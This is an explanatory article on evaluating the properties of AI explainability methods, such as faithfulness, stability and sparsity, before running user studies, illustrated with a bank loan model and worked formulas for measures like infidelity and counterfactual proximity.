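# Evaluating the Properties of Explainability Methods Before User Studies

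## Why test an explainer before testing it on people

Explainability methods produce accounts of why an AI model gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) evaluate these methods in two main ways. They can run a user study, in which people receive and use the explanations, or they can examine the method itself by analysis and computation, without participants. Many researchers treat the user study as the final test. Examining the method costs much less, and some researchers have proposed doing it systematically beforehand to prepare for the user study.

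Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and the loan officers who make the final decisions want to know why the model gave an applicant a low score. The bank's data team has found four software packages that could supply reasons, but it can afford only one experiment with loan officers. Testing each package with every combination of two screen layouts and three explanation lengths would mean testing 24 versions, which would take 720 officers at 30 per version. The team therefore needs grounds for discarding most of the versions before any officer sees one.

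User studies of explainers can have very few qualified participants. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) compared three explanation packages on the model of a working fraud-detection system, measuring how quickly and accurately three professional fraud analysts reviewed transactions. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied the same three packages, again with three analysts. When participants are this scarce, researchers need a good reason to include each version in the comparison.

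### The basic terms

A model here is a program that has learned from past data to turn an input (such as an applicant's details) into an output (such as a score, or a recommendation to approve or refuse). An explainer is a method, with its software, for explaining a model's outputs or behaviour.

The most common explanations for a loan model would be feature attributions, which give each feature, or item of the input such as income, a number for its contribution to the output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names LIME and SHAP as the well-known examples. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the features, using a rule from game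 theory for sharing a payoff among players. With either explainer, an officer might see that three open loans lowered the score a lot, income lowered it a little, and a long employment record raised it.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have recommended approval if the applicant had two open loans instead of three.

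A property is a characteristic of an explainer or its explanations that a researcher can assess without studying how people use them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the explainer again. Sparsity is how few features the explanation uses. Property evaluation is the systematic assessment of such properties. A user study is an experiment in which a researcher gives people explanations and measures their performance, understanding or judgement.

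### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how closely they involve real people and real tasks, and most later writing on the subject uses this scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. For example, loan officers would decide applications with and without the explanations, and the team would count their errors. This gives direct evidence of whether the explanations help people do the task, but it is the most expensive level of evaluation because experts' time is scarce. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should check how well human-written explanations do in the same task. Sokol and Vogt (2024) reviewed the evaluation literature in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* and concluded that such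 results tend not to hold outside the setting that produced them.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants can stand in for experts, which makes the pool larger and lowers the cost. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). These experiments suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand under time pressure. However, Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that realistic studies can give very different results from simplified ones.

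Property evaluation is a form of functionally grounded evaluation, which involves no people. A researcher computes a formal measure as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, without having to pay participants or get ethics approval. The result shows whether the explainer has the property, but it doesn't directly show whether a loan officer would benefit from the explanations.

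Testing an explainer before the user study seems to reverse the order some researchers recommend. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the general class of model or explanation, though they also allowed it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, are stricter and accept it only as an addition to studies with people.

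Separating a kind of explanation from a particular explainer resolves much of the conflict. Earlier experiments may give the bank reason to think that people can use counterfactual explanations in general, but they don't show whether this package produces correct ones for this loan model. The team can check that by computation. Sokol and Vogt take the separation further with a framework in which a new algorithm for an established kind of explanation needs only algorithmic validation, while a new kind of explanation or a new way of presenting it needs a user study. That seems too generous, because they also found that results from user studies generalize poorly across settings, so a bank would still want to see its own officers use the package.

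### The 2020 proposal

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes that every explainer should come with a fact sheet, a document that reports its properties under fixed headings. In the discussion, the paper calls systematic evaluation of properties "a useful precursor to user studies". That sentence combines three uses of such evaluation that are worth separating.

One benefit of testing explainers first is that the results help the team design the user study. If two of the bank's four packages give nearly identical attributions for every past applicant, the team gains little by testing both on people. If a counterfactual package repeatedly produces explanations that require changing the applicant's age, the team can fix or drop it before the study. Sokol and Flach give a similar example, in which a borrower can pay back a loan before reapplying but can't act on an explanation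 based on age.

Another reason to test an explainer first is to show what it can do and where it falls short. Sokol and Flach point out that a method may have a property in theory but lose it in implementation, because of a programmer's choices or the data in a particular application. The result is a capability gap, where the explainer does less than the method is supposed to do or the task requires. Someone who reads only the paper describing the method will miss this gap.

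The remaining use of the assessment is to show compliance with good practice, perhaps to a regulator or certification body. This is useful even if no user study follows. Sokol and Flach mention the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection law as one reason an organisation might need a record of the assessment.

Sokol and Flach's main evidence for their proposal is the history of LIME. They did not compare user studies that followed a property evaluation with studies that did not. After LIME's publication, other researchers found that its explanations were unstable and could misdescribe the model's behaviour near the case being explained. Sokol and Flach argue that a list of requirements like theirs could have prevented some of these problems, and they supply a completed fact sheet for LIME. But they wrote the sheet after the faults were known, so it shows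 that a fact sheet can record such faults, not whether filling one in at the start would have revealed them. The case for evaluating properties first depends more on the weaknesses of user studies.

### What a user study does badly

User studies are slow, which was a problem for Li and colleagues (2021) when they built the explainer in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*. Like most machine-learning software, it had settings to tune, which is usually done by trying thousands of combinations and keeping the best. The team couldn't show every combination to users, so they wrote automatic measures instead. One measured faithfulness by checking whether the explainer's simplified network reproduced the original network's predictions. User studies are also harder to revise. Sokol and Vogt observe that a researcher who later thinks of another computational measure can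 usually add it with little effort, whereas changing a user study means recruiting people again.

User studies can also include only a small number of cases, because participants tire. Li and colleagues note that a small selection can raise the suspicion that the researchers picked cases on which their method does well. The bank's team could show each officer perhaps twenty or thirty applications, but it could compute an explainer's stability over every application in its archive.

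Li and colleagues suggest borrowing from medicine, where small drug trials precede a large one. Many drugs succeed in the first two stages and fail in the third, and they say that medical researchers publish those failures too, which computer scientists often have little incentive to do. All the stages they describe involve people, so they are recommending a small user study before a big one. Property evaluation is closer to the laboratory work that precedes the first trial. The same logic still applies, because an early stage can remove candidates that would fail with little effort, but passing it doesn't guarantee success later. Baer and colleagues, for example, found that only some differences in the correctness of explanations affected how well people predicted a model's decisions.

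The most serious weakness is that a user study may not show why an explainer failed to help. Suppose the bank runs its study with a LIME display and the officers decide no better than before. The officers may be unable to use feature attributions, or this software may attribute the score to the wrong features. The bar chart may have confused them, or the explainer may have accurately reported that the loan model relies on something it shouldn't. These problems need different remedies, but the officers' error rate is the same under all of them. Sokol and Vogt argue more generally that a study of the whole system may not provide enough detail to assign success or failure to any one component. They compare the alternative, testing in stages, to software engineering, where programmers test each unit alone, then units together, then the full system, and only then ask whether it meets users' needs.

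In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) draw on earlier work to argue that visual inspection cannot show whether an unreasonable-looking explanation comes from an error in the model's reasoning or an error in the explainer. If the bank's explainer attributes a refusal to the applicant's postcode, the explainer may be broken or the model may be discriminatory. The team would want to know which before showing anyone the screen.

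A faulty explainer can also do well with people. In many of their user studies, Li and colleagues found that simple heatmaps (coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that supposedly mattered) raised participants' trust in a network but did not help them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse. If the researchers had asked only about trust, the heatmaps would have looked like a success. Sokol and Vogt regard effective but incorrect explanations as dangerous, and correct but ineffective ones as merely a waste of effort.

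Evaluating an explainer's properties first would not prevent every failed study, though. Li and colleagues tested one explainer on a task they expected non-experts to find hard, sorting breast cancer cells into four categories. After a little practice, the participants did almost as well as the network, so the explanations had no room to help. On a harder task, telling apart similar species of seagull, the explanations raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. The difference came from the difficulty of the task, which a small pilot with people might have revealed but no measurement of the explainer's properties would have.

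### How often anyone does either

The best recent figures come from *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026). They examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, which they dated to 2023 and 2024, although their appendix also lists one 2025 conference. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. A language model read the papers and answered yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, which is reassuring overall but weak evidence of accuracy on any single question. The 56% also includes papers whose tests were weak, and testing faithfulness alone falls well short of a systematic assessment.

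Other counts of user studies differ widely. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new method, and found that one in five evaluated it with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found only 0.7%, or 128 papers out of 18,254. That figure is probably much too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "user interview" but not for "user study". They note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. By any of these counts, studies with people are the exception, at least outside human-computer interaction conferences, where they are more common.

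Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explainers, about 70% of them in academia. Only four (11.8%) had used a user study to evaluate whether their explanations were correct. Quantitative measures were more common (35.3%), and the most common check was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge (44.1%), although a mismatch could come from either a bad explainer or a bad model. Asked why they had picked their method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

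## What a systematic assessment of an explainer covers

Sokol and Flach's fact sheet lists 36 descriptors to check when assessing an explainer, in five groups: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. They collected these from criteria that other researchers in computer science and the social sciences had proposed or had used without stating them. Some descriptors, such as faithfulness, are properties that a team has to test, while others are facts about the software, such as the kinds of model it can explain. A team planning a user study needs both, since a single fact about the software can make the study impossible.

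### Which cases the study can include

The nine functional descriptors cover what an engineer would want to know before installing the software. Six concern the match between explainer and model: the model's type of learning, the type of problem it solves, the model families the explainer supports, the feature types it accepts, whether it covers data, whole models or single predictions, and whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a second model that approximates it. The bank's team can look most of these up, and a mismatch rules a package out.

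An explanation's scope is the range of predictions it covers. A local explanation covers one prediction, a cohort explanation covers a subgroup (say, self-employed applicants), and a global explanation covers the whole model. Scope limits what the team can fairly ask participants. An officer who has seen a local explanation of one refusal has little basis for predicting the model's output for a different applicant. If the study asks for such predictions, low scores will reflect the choice of task as much as the explainer.

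Caveats and assumptions include restrictions such as a maximum text length, or the assumption that features vary independently. The team needs to know these to choose its cases. For example, applicants with high incomes may tend to request larger loans, so an explainer that assumes independence could give misleading numbers for many of the bank's applications. The team could exclude the worst cases, but it would then learn less about how the package performs in ordinary use.

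Computational complexity, or how much time and memory the explainer needs, determines whether officers can request explanations during the study. *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, Sokol's slides about the fact sheet, separates real-time explanations from off-line ones. The team can still use a slow explainer if it chooses the applications and computes every explanation before the study.

### Who takes part and what they do

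The ten operational descriptors concern how people use the explainer. Audience matters most for recruitment. Sokol and Flach separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of machine learning, and an explanation may require either. If the bank's explanations use lending terms that only officers know, a cheaper study with members of the public would mostly measure how little the participants know about lending.

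An explanation's function is its intended purpose, such as supporting a decision, finding faults in a model or checking the model for unfair treatment. The task in a user study should match that function. If a study tested an explainer meant for engineers on loan officers, they might get nothing from it, and the team would learn little from the failure.

The distinction between causality and actionability affects which answers the team should mark as correct. An applicant who learns that the model would have approved her with two open loans instead of three can repay one and change the model's output. This doesn't show that a third loan causes people to default, since the model may only have picked up a correlation. Most explanations are not causal, and Sokol and Flach want users to know this. The team can check the answer to "What would the model recommend if she repaid a loan?" by running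 the model, but it can't check "Would repaying a loan make her a safer borrower?" that way. A participant who answers the second question from the explanation has misread it.

The medium (numbers, a plot, text or a formal argument) and the form of interaction affect how well the team can control the experiment. When officers can question the explainer, two of them may see different explanations of the same application, so the team has to record what each one saw. Sokol and Flach warn that people looking at images may not notice every change, which is called change blindness, and recommend highlighting the change.

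Another descriptor is whether participants need to understand the data or the model. Sokol and Flach contrast a room's temperature, which anyone understands, with a squared sum of its temperature and height. The other four operational descriptors are less important for a study. They are whether the explanation gives associations, contrasts or causes, whether it uses the original features or translated ones, whether explainability reduces the model's accuracy, and whether the explanation draws on the model, the data or both.

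### What participants can learn from an explanation

The eleven usability descriptors cover explanations from the recipient's side. One of them, soundness, is Sokol and Flach's term for faithfulness. If the team has measured soundness for every application in the study, it can learn more about why officers made mistakes by comparing their errors on accurately and inaccurately explained cases.

Completeness, as Sokol and Flach define it, is how well an explanation holds beyond the case it was produced for. One simple measure is the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. The team should know this before it asks officers to apply what they learn from one applicant's explanation to other applicants. A related descriptor, contextfullness, is whether the explanation is presented with its limits. Sokol's example is a note that a loan explanation holds only for people older than 25.

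Complexity and parsimony are easy to confuse. Complexity is whether the terms of the explanation suit the recipient. For example, a diagnosis explained to a patient should refer to symptoms, not to the underlying biology. Parsimony is how little the explanation contains, which for most explainers is the same as sparsity. The team can use parsimony to estimate how many applications an officer will get through in an hour, and complexity to help decide whether participants need training first.

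An explanation is coherent if it agrees with what the recipient already believes. Sokol and Flach point out that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their beliefs, so loan officers may accept an explanation mainly because it matches their own opinion of the borrower. A team worried about this could ask officers for their opinion before showing them the explanation.

Chronology matters less but could still affect a result. If an applicant has three open loans and repaying any one would be enough for approval, people find the most recent loan the most natural reason for the refusal. A package that names one of the three at random might do worse with officers, even though its explanations are just as accurate. The remaining usability descriptors are whether users can steer the explanation, act on it, learn something new from it and have it adapted to what they know.

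### Stability, privacy and earlier evidence

Explanation invariance, one of four descriptors in the safety group, combines two requirements that Sokol and Flach call "stable" and "consistent". A stable explainer gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same input. A consistent one gives similar explanations for similar inputs, and comparable explanations of the same input across different models trained on the same data. The team learns from this descriptor whether every officer will see the same explanation for an application. If repeated runs differ, the team can store one explanation per application and show it to every officer. This makes the experiment cleaner but hides a fault that officers would encounter in daily use. The team could instead generate several explanations per application and treat the variation as part of what it is testing.

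Information leakage is how much an explanation reveals about the model or its training data. Explanations of a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by its resemblance to past cases, can reveal the past cases themselves. The bank might show those to its own officers but not to paid participants online. Counterfactual explanations can reveal a model's exact thresholds. In one of Sokol's examples, the applicant would have been approved if older than 30, and according to the accompanying note, this threshold applies to incomes above £25,000. A participant who sees several such explanations could work out the rule and apply it from memory. Their later answers would then be weak evidence about the explanation on the screen at the time.

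Explanation misuse is possible because explanations leak information about the model, so the assessment covers how many explanations someone would need to copy the model or game it. Explanation quality depends on the model's confidence and on the data. If the model's confidence is low, its explanation will probably be uninformative, and a counterfactual may describe a combination of features that hardly any real applicant has. The team can use the explanation quality descriptor to find unsuitable applications before an officer wastes time on them.

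The two validation descriptors cover earlier user studies and earlier synthetic experiments, which are tests without participants. Sokol and Flach want both to be run in a setting similar to the intended one. For example, a package that did well with radiologists reading scans still needs testing with loan officers before it is used for loan decisions.

### What needs analysis, measurement or people

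Sokol and Flach divide their descriptors by how a researcher can assess them. Some have a definite answer that the researcher can state outright or measure. Others depend on context or opinion, so the researcher has to argue for an answer or run a user study.

Analysis is enough for most of the functional and operational descriptors. Someone who reads the method's mathematics and documentation can establish its scope, its assumptions and whether its explanations are causal. Running time, soundness, completeness, parsimony and invariance must be measured on the actual model and data. Leakage requires both analysis, to show that a counterfactual can expose a threshold, and testing, to show how many explanations it takes to find that threshold.

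Coherence, novelty, complexity and personalisation depend on what the recipient already knows, so assessing them ultimately requires people. A computer can check only the basics, such as whether an explanation respects the order of numbers. Measuring a related property is not a substitute. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) distinguish the quality of the information from the understanding it produces, and warn that understanding cannot be deduced from information quality. They also cite evidence that people sometimes find a large model easier to comprehend than a small one. A short explanation may therefore still be too complex for its audience.

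The answers also depend on what the assessor examined. Sokol distinguishes the general approach, the algorithm and the code, which can differ. For example, a person can in theory question a counterfactual explanation by asking about a different change ("What if I kept the loan but earned more?"), but a particular package may offer only one fixed sentence and no way to ask. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend marking whether each part of a sheet refers to the algorithm, the implementation or a mixture, and numbering the versions. The implementation matters most for a user study because participants see only what the software produces.

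### Two other lists

Nauta and colleagues organised their review around twelve properties, which they call Co-12. The six that concern content are correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others) and covariate complexity (whether its features mean something to people). The three that concern presentation are compactness, composition (the explanation's format) and confidence (whether it includes a measure of certainty). The three that concern the user are context, coherence and controllability.

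This list is narrower than the fact sheet because it covers only the quality of explanations. Nauta and colleagues leave out running time, privacy, safety, causality and fairness, but they give at least one computational test for each property they include. They found six tests that mainly measure correctness, and only one each for consistency, composition, confidence and controllability. Among the papers that introduced a method and measured its quality, most measured one or two of the twelve properties. Those that measured only one often chose coherence, which can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

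In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) started with existing measures. They found 362 publications that proposed one, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and assigned each group to one or more of seven properties. Parsimony and plausibility concern how people will receive the explanation, while coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency concern its technical reliability. Eighteen of the 41 groups directly measure fidelity, but only two measure coverage, two measure consistency and one measures efficiency. A low count doesn't mean that a property is hard to measure, since efficiency can be measured by timing the explainer.

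Dembinsky and colleagues also sort the groups into five levels by how far each measure depends on the model and data or interferes with them. At the lowest level, a researcher looks only at the explanation and the input, for instance by counting features. At the next two, the researcher observes the model's behaviour or changes its inputs. At the fourth, the researcher alters the model, perhaps by retraining it. The fifth requires special data or a special model for which the right explanation is already known. The first three levels suit a team about to run a study because they can test the explanations that participants will see. The upper two test the method more generally, and a good result doesn't guarantee good explanations of the bank's own loan model.

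| What the researcher checks | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model | Soundness | Correctness | Fidelity |
| How much the explanation covers | Completeness (other cases) | Completeness (the model's reasoning or output) | Part of fidelity |
| Same input, same explanation | Invariance: "stable" | Consistency | Consistency |
| Similar inputs, similar explanations | Invariance: "consistent" | Continuity | Continuity |
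| Brevity | Parsimony | Compactness | Parsimony |
| Fit with people's beliefs | Coherence | Coherence | Plausibility |
| User's control | Interactiveness | Controllability | Left out |
| Running time | Computational complexity | Left out | Efficiency |
| An explanation for every input | No separate heading | No separate heading | Coverage |
| Leaks about data or model | Information leakage | Left out | Left out |

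All three lists include agreement with the model, repeatability, similar treatment of similar cases, brevity and fit with people's beliefs. They agree much less on terminology. In the fact sheet, "consistent" means that an explainer treats similar inputs alike, but in the other two lists it means that the explainer treats identical inputs alike. If one of the bank's suppliers advertises high consistency, the team has to ask which of the two the supplier measured.

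"Completeness" is more confusing because Sokol and Flach use it for how well an explanation applies to other cases, while Nauta and colleagues use it for how much of the model the explanation describes. The same calculation can therefore appear under different headings. Comparing the explainer's predictions with the model's measures soundness according to Sokol and Flach, but Nauta and colleagues call this test "fidelity" and classify it under completeness.

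Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness because the two are hard to test separately, and because an explanation that omits an important feature misrepresents the model. Speith and Langer keep them separate because an explanation can be accurate without mentioning every factor. The separation seems useful for a user study, since the bank would respond differently to an officer who lacked information because an explanation was incomplete than to one who was misled by a false explanation.

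Researchers also disagree about whether different models should receive similar explanations. Sokol and Flach would ideally like comparable explanations for models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. They have the better argument where the explanation is supposed to describe the model. If the bank replaces its loan model and the explanations don't change, they may not depend on the model.

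The table omits two properties that could still affect how officers perform. Dembinsky and colleagues drop controllability partly because the only test they found for it needs users, and they drop composition because it describes a format. A package could therefore pass all seven of their checks and still fail because of its screen layout.

### What "systematic" can mean

In a literature review, the philosopher Timo Speith found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, according to *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a research seminar held in spring 2025. The findings were preliminary, and the number overstates the variety because many of the terms were synonyms or overlapped. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that different works often use "property" and "evaluation metric" interchangeably, so some of the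 250 may be different ways of measuring the same property. Shared definitions would make duplicates easier to remove, but *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* reports that the field has no standard formal definitions even of soundness, completeness and faithfulness.

A systematic assessment therefore can't cover everything. Sokol describes the fact sheet's own list as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. An assessment can still be systematic in a weaker but useful sense if the team chooses its properties and definitions before it sees any results, applies them to every candidate, and gives a reason for each heading it skips. Otherwise, a developer with 250 properties to choose from could nearly always find a few on which a favourite explainer does best.

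Sokol and Flach acknowledge that a full fact sheet takes a lot of labour, and they let people complete as much or as little of it as they want. That probably helps adoption, but two sheets with different gaps are hard to compare. None of the lists specifies what score is good enough. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures have a clear threshold, and suggest comparing an explainer with a random or naive one instead.

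### When properties conflict

Even with a fixed list of properties, the team is unlikely to find one explainer that does best on all of them. It also can't choose by a single property, because a useless explainer can score perfectly on one. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights an entire image, which leaves nothing out but doesn't show the viewer which parts matter. Similarly, an explainer that names the same concept for every input gives short, perfectly stable explanations, but most of them are almost certainly wrong.

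Soundness often conflicts with completeness. "This applicant was refused because of her third open loan" may be exactly right but apply to few other people. "Applicants with three open loans get refused" applies to many more, but it is false for those whose high income outweighs the loans. Sokol and Flach say this trade-off is common among explainers that work with any model. Their paper also says that basic counterfactuals favour completeness over soundness because they are specific to one case. By their own definitions it should be the other way round, and Sokol's slides give counterfactuals a tick for soundness and a cross for completeness.

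Sparsity can similarly conflict with faithfulness. Suppose an applicant's score is 12 points below average, and SHAP divides the gap into −8 for open loans, −3 for income, −3 for postcode, −2 for everything else and +4 for a long employment record. If the screen has room for only the two largest numbers, officers see −8 and +4. Both are correct, but they add up to −4, a third of the real gap. This may satisfy an officer who wants the main reason for the low score, but an auditor looking for discrimination would miss the postcode, the most important item for that purpose.

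Precision can conflict with privacy. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting leakage by replacing exact thresholds with vague directions such as "slightly more". The bank's model would then be harder to copy, but an applicant wouldn't know how much to repay, and a participant in a counterfactual simulation might not be able to tell whether a given change was large enough.

Researchers have proposed general rules for resolving such conflicts. Sokol and Flach cite an experiment with music recommendations whose authors concluded that completeness should come before soundness, but they also cite others who think this depends on the application. Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. Their order makes sense as a default because convincing but incorrect explanations are dangerous. But they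 accept that particular uses may call for different weights, and the order doesn't determine how much fidelity to give up for a screen that officers can read in time.

What an assessment should cover depends on what people will do with the explanation. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) proposes weighing criteria by typical uses of explanations, and reports a survey in which XAI experts and crowd workers ranked the criteria for different uses. For an audit, Stumpf and colleagues prioritise fidelity, stability and coverage, along with the auditor's understanding and trust, and set aside how well people and the AI perform together. They treat that joint performance as a main measure, and end users' satisfaction as less important, when experts use explanations to improve a model.

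The bank's officers make the final decision, so they mainly need to notice when the model is wrong about each applicant. The team should therefore put soundness on individual applications first, and it can accept explanations that don't carry over to other applicants. It should also show enough features for officers to spot a bad reason, even if each decision takes a little longer. If the bank wanted letters telling customers why it had refused them, it would have good reason to prefer a shorter explanation that suggests a change the customer could make, and it might choose a different package.

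## How the properties are measured and how the measures fail

Once the bank's team has decided to put soundness first, it has to choose among many formulas for measuring it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that listed over 100 mathematical formulations of explanation properties, more than 23 of them for robustness (roughly, stability). Most of the common measures rest on a few ideas, and they can be calculated by hand for a small model.

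### Three ways to measure faithfulness

An attribution implies a prediction that the team can check. If SHAP gives an applicant's open loans −8 points, replacing them with an ordinary number of loans should raise the score by about 8. If the score rises by only 6, the explanation is off by 2. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) made this check into a measure called infidelity, which is a form of local reconstruction error:

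infidelity = average of [φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

x is the applicant's record, f(x) is the model's score, φ is the list of attributions, and I is a change that the researcher makes to the record. φ·I is the drop in the score that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. The researcher makes many changes and averages the squared differences between the two drops, so zero is a perfect result. The formula treats each attribution as an effect per unit of its feature. SHAP's attributions are totals, so the team should count each deleted feature as one unit. For LIME, the team can make new altered copies of the record and compare the outputs of LIME's linear model on them with those of the bank's model.

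Other tests ignore the size of the attributions and use only their order. The researcher deletes the top-ranked features, usually by replacing them with a neutral value called a baseline, and records how the output changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two common versions:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k features)

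sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top k features)

In both, f(x) is the model's support for the output it gave, such as the probability of refusal. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output depended on those features. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means those features were nearly enough to produce the output on their own. To avoid picking a value of k, researchers can delete the features one after another and measure the area under the resulting curve. The insertion test instead starts from the baseline and restores the top-ranked features first.

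The remaining approach is to compare the explanation with a known right answer. If S is the set of features that the explainer ranks highest and G is the set that truly matters, a common score is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

overlap = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

Suppose an explainer picks open loans, income and postcode, but the model uses open loans, income and employment record. The two sets contain four different features and share two of them, so the score is 0.5. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that proposed some version of this test, more than for any other group of measures in their review.

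G is hard to know. If people mark the features they think should matter, the test measures plausibility instead. Researchers can generate artificial data in which only certain features are informative, but Baer and colleagues point out that even an accurate model may not rely on the features the researchers intended. Building the model by hand as well is safer. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial datasets with handcrafted neural networks, so the behaviour to be explained is known in advance. The bank could use these to catch an explainer that fails on easy cases.

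### Stability and sparsity

To measure stability, a researcher makes small changes to the input and looks for the largest resulting change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input:

instability = largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, for x′ near x

The double bars stand for distance, usually the square root of the summed squared differences. A low value means a stable explanation. In some neural networks, the explanation can change abruptly at a point, so the ratio has no upper limit. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* therefore proposes max-sensitivity, which drops the division and reports the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of x. Max-sensitivity is easier to estimate by trying random nearby inputs, but a random search can miss the input that changes the explanation most and make the explainer look more stable than it is.

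A low value isn't always better. If the bank's model treats a third open loan very differently from a second, a faithful explanation has to change sharply between them. The team should also rescale the features before measuring distance, because otherwise a £1 change in income counts as much as one more loan.

Retraining the model produces a different kind of instability, some of it unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. For example, two equally accurate loan models might rank the number of loans and the total debt in opposite orders. A ranking that always puts the number of loans first is stable but wrong for about half of such models. Calling the two features tied avoids the error but leaves the ranking incomplete. So if the explanations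 on the officers' screens change after the bank retrains its model, the explainer may not be the cause.

Sparsity is the number of features with a non-zero attribution. In practice, the team has to choose a cut-off, because SHAP can give dozens of features attributions too small to be worth showing.

### Measures for counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation proposes a changed record x′, so it needs different measures. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, give the usual definitions:

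- Validity: whether the model gives the desired output for x′.
- Proximity: the total size of the changes, Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- Sparsity: the number of features for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ.
- Closeness to the data: the average distance from x′ to its k nearest training cases (they use k = 5).

Lower numbers are better for the last three. Proximity depends heavily on units. Suppose an applicant would get a loan either by closing one existing loan or by earning £5,000 more. In raw units, the changes are 1 and 5,000, so closing the loan looks far easier. If the team divides each feature by its range in the bank's data, say 10 loans and £100,000, the changes become 0.1 and 0.05, and earning more looks easier. Neither calculation measures how hard each change would be for the applicant.

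Averages can also hide failures. Liedeker and colleagues ran one counterfactual method on three public datasets and obtained valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset, and 25 of 60 heart patients. A method that fails on the hard cases can still have excellent average proximity because only its successes are counted, so evaluations should report the validity rate alongside every other score. Dembinsky and colleagues add that many counterfactual methods search directly for the nearest valid record, so for these methods a good proximity score mainly shows that the search worked.

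### A worked example

Take a model with two features, f = 2a + ab, and an input where a and b are both 1. The output is 3. The baseline for each feature is 0.

Gradient times input explains this output by multiplying each feature's value by the model's slope with respect to that feature. The slope for a is 2 + b = 3 and the slope for b is a = 1, so the attributions are (3, 1). Shapley values, which SHAP uses, are found by adding the features one at a time and averaging each feature's effect on the output over the possible orders. Adding a first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding it second raises it from 0 to 3, so a gets 2.5. Adding b first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the output from 2 to 3, so b gets 0.5.

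Deleting only a lowers the output by 3, and deleting only b lowers it by 1. Gradient times input matches both effects exactly, while the Shapley values miss each by 0.5. But deleting both features lowers the output by 3, which matches the sum of the Shapley values, while gradient times input adds up to 4. The difference comes from the term ab, which disappears when either feature is deleted. Gradient times input therefore counts it in full for both features, while the Shapley values split it between them.

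These are the results on several tests, with a blank explanation, (0, 0), for comparison. Lower is better except for the correlation.

| Test | Gradient times input | Shapley values | Blank explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, deleting one feature at a time | 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Infidelity, deleting both together | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Correlation with single-deletion effects | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
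| Stability ratio, moving b to 1.1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Stability ratio, moving a to 1.1 | 3.16 | 2.55 | 0 |
| Non-zero attributions | 2 | 2 | 0 |

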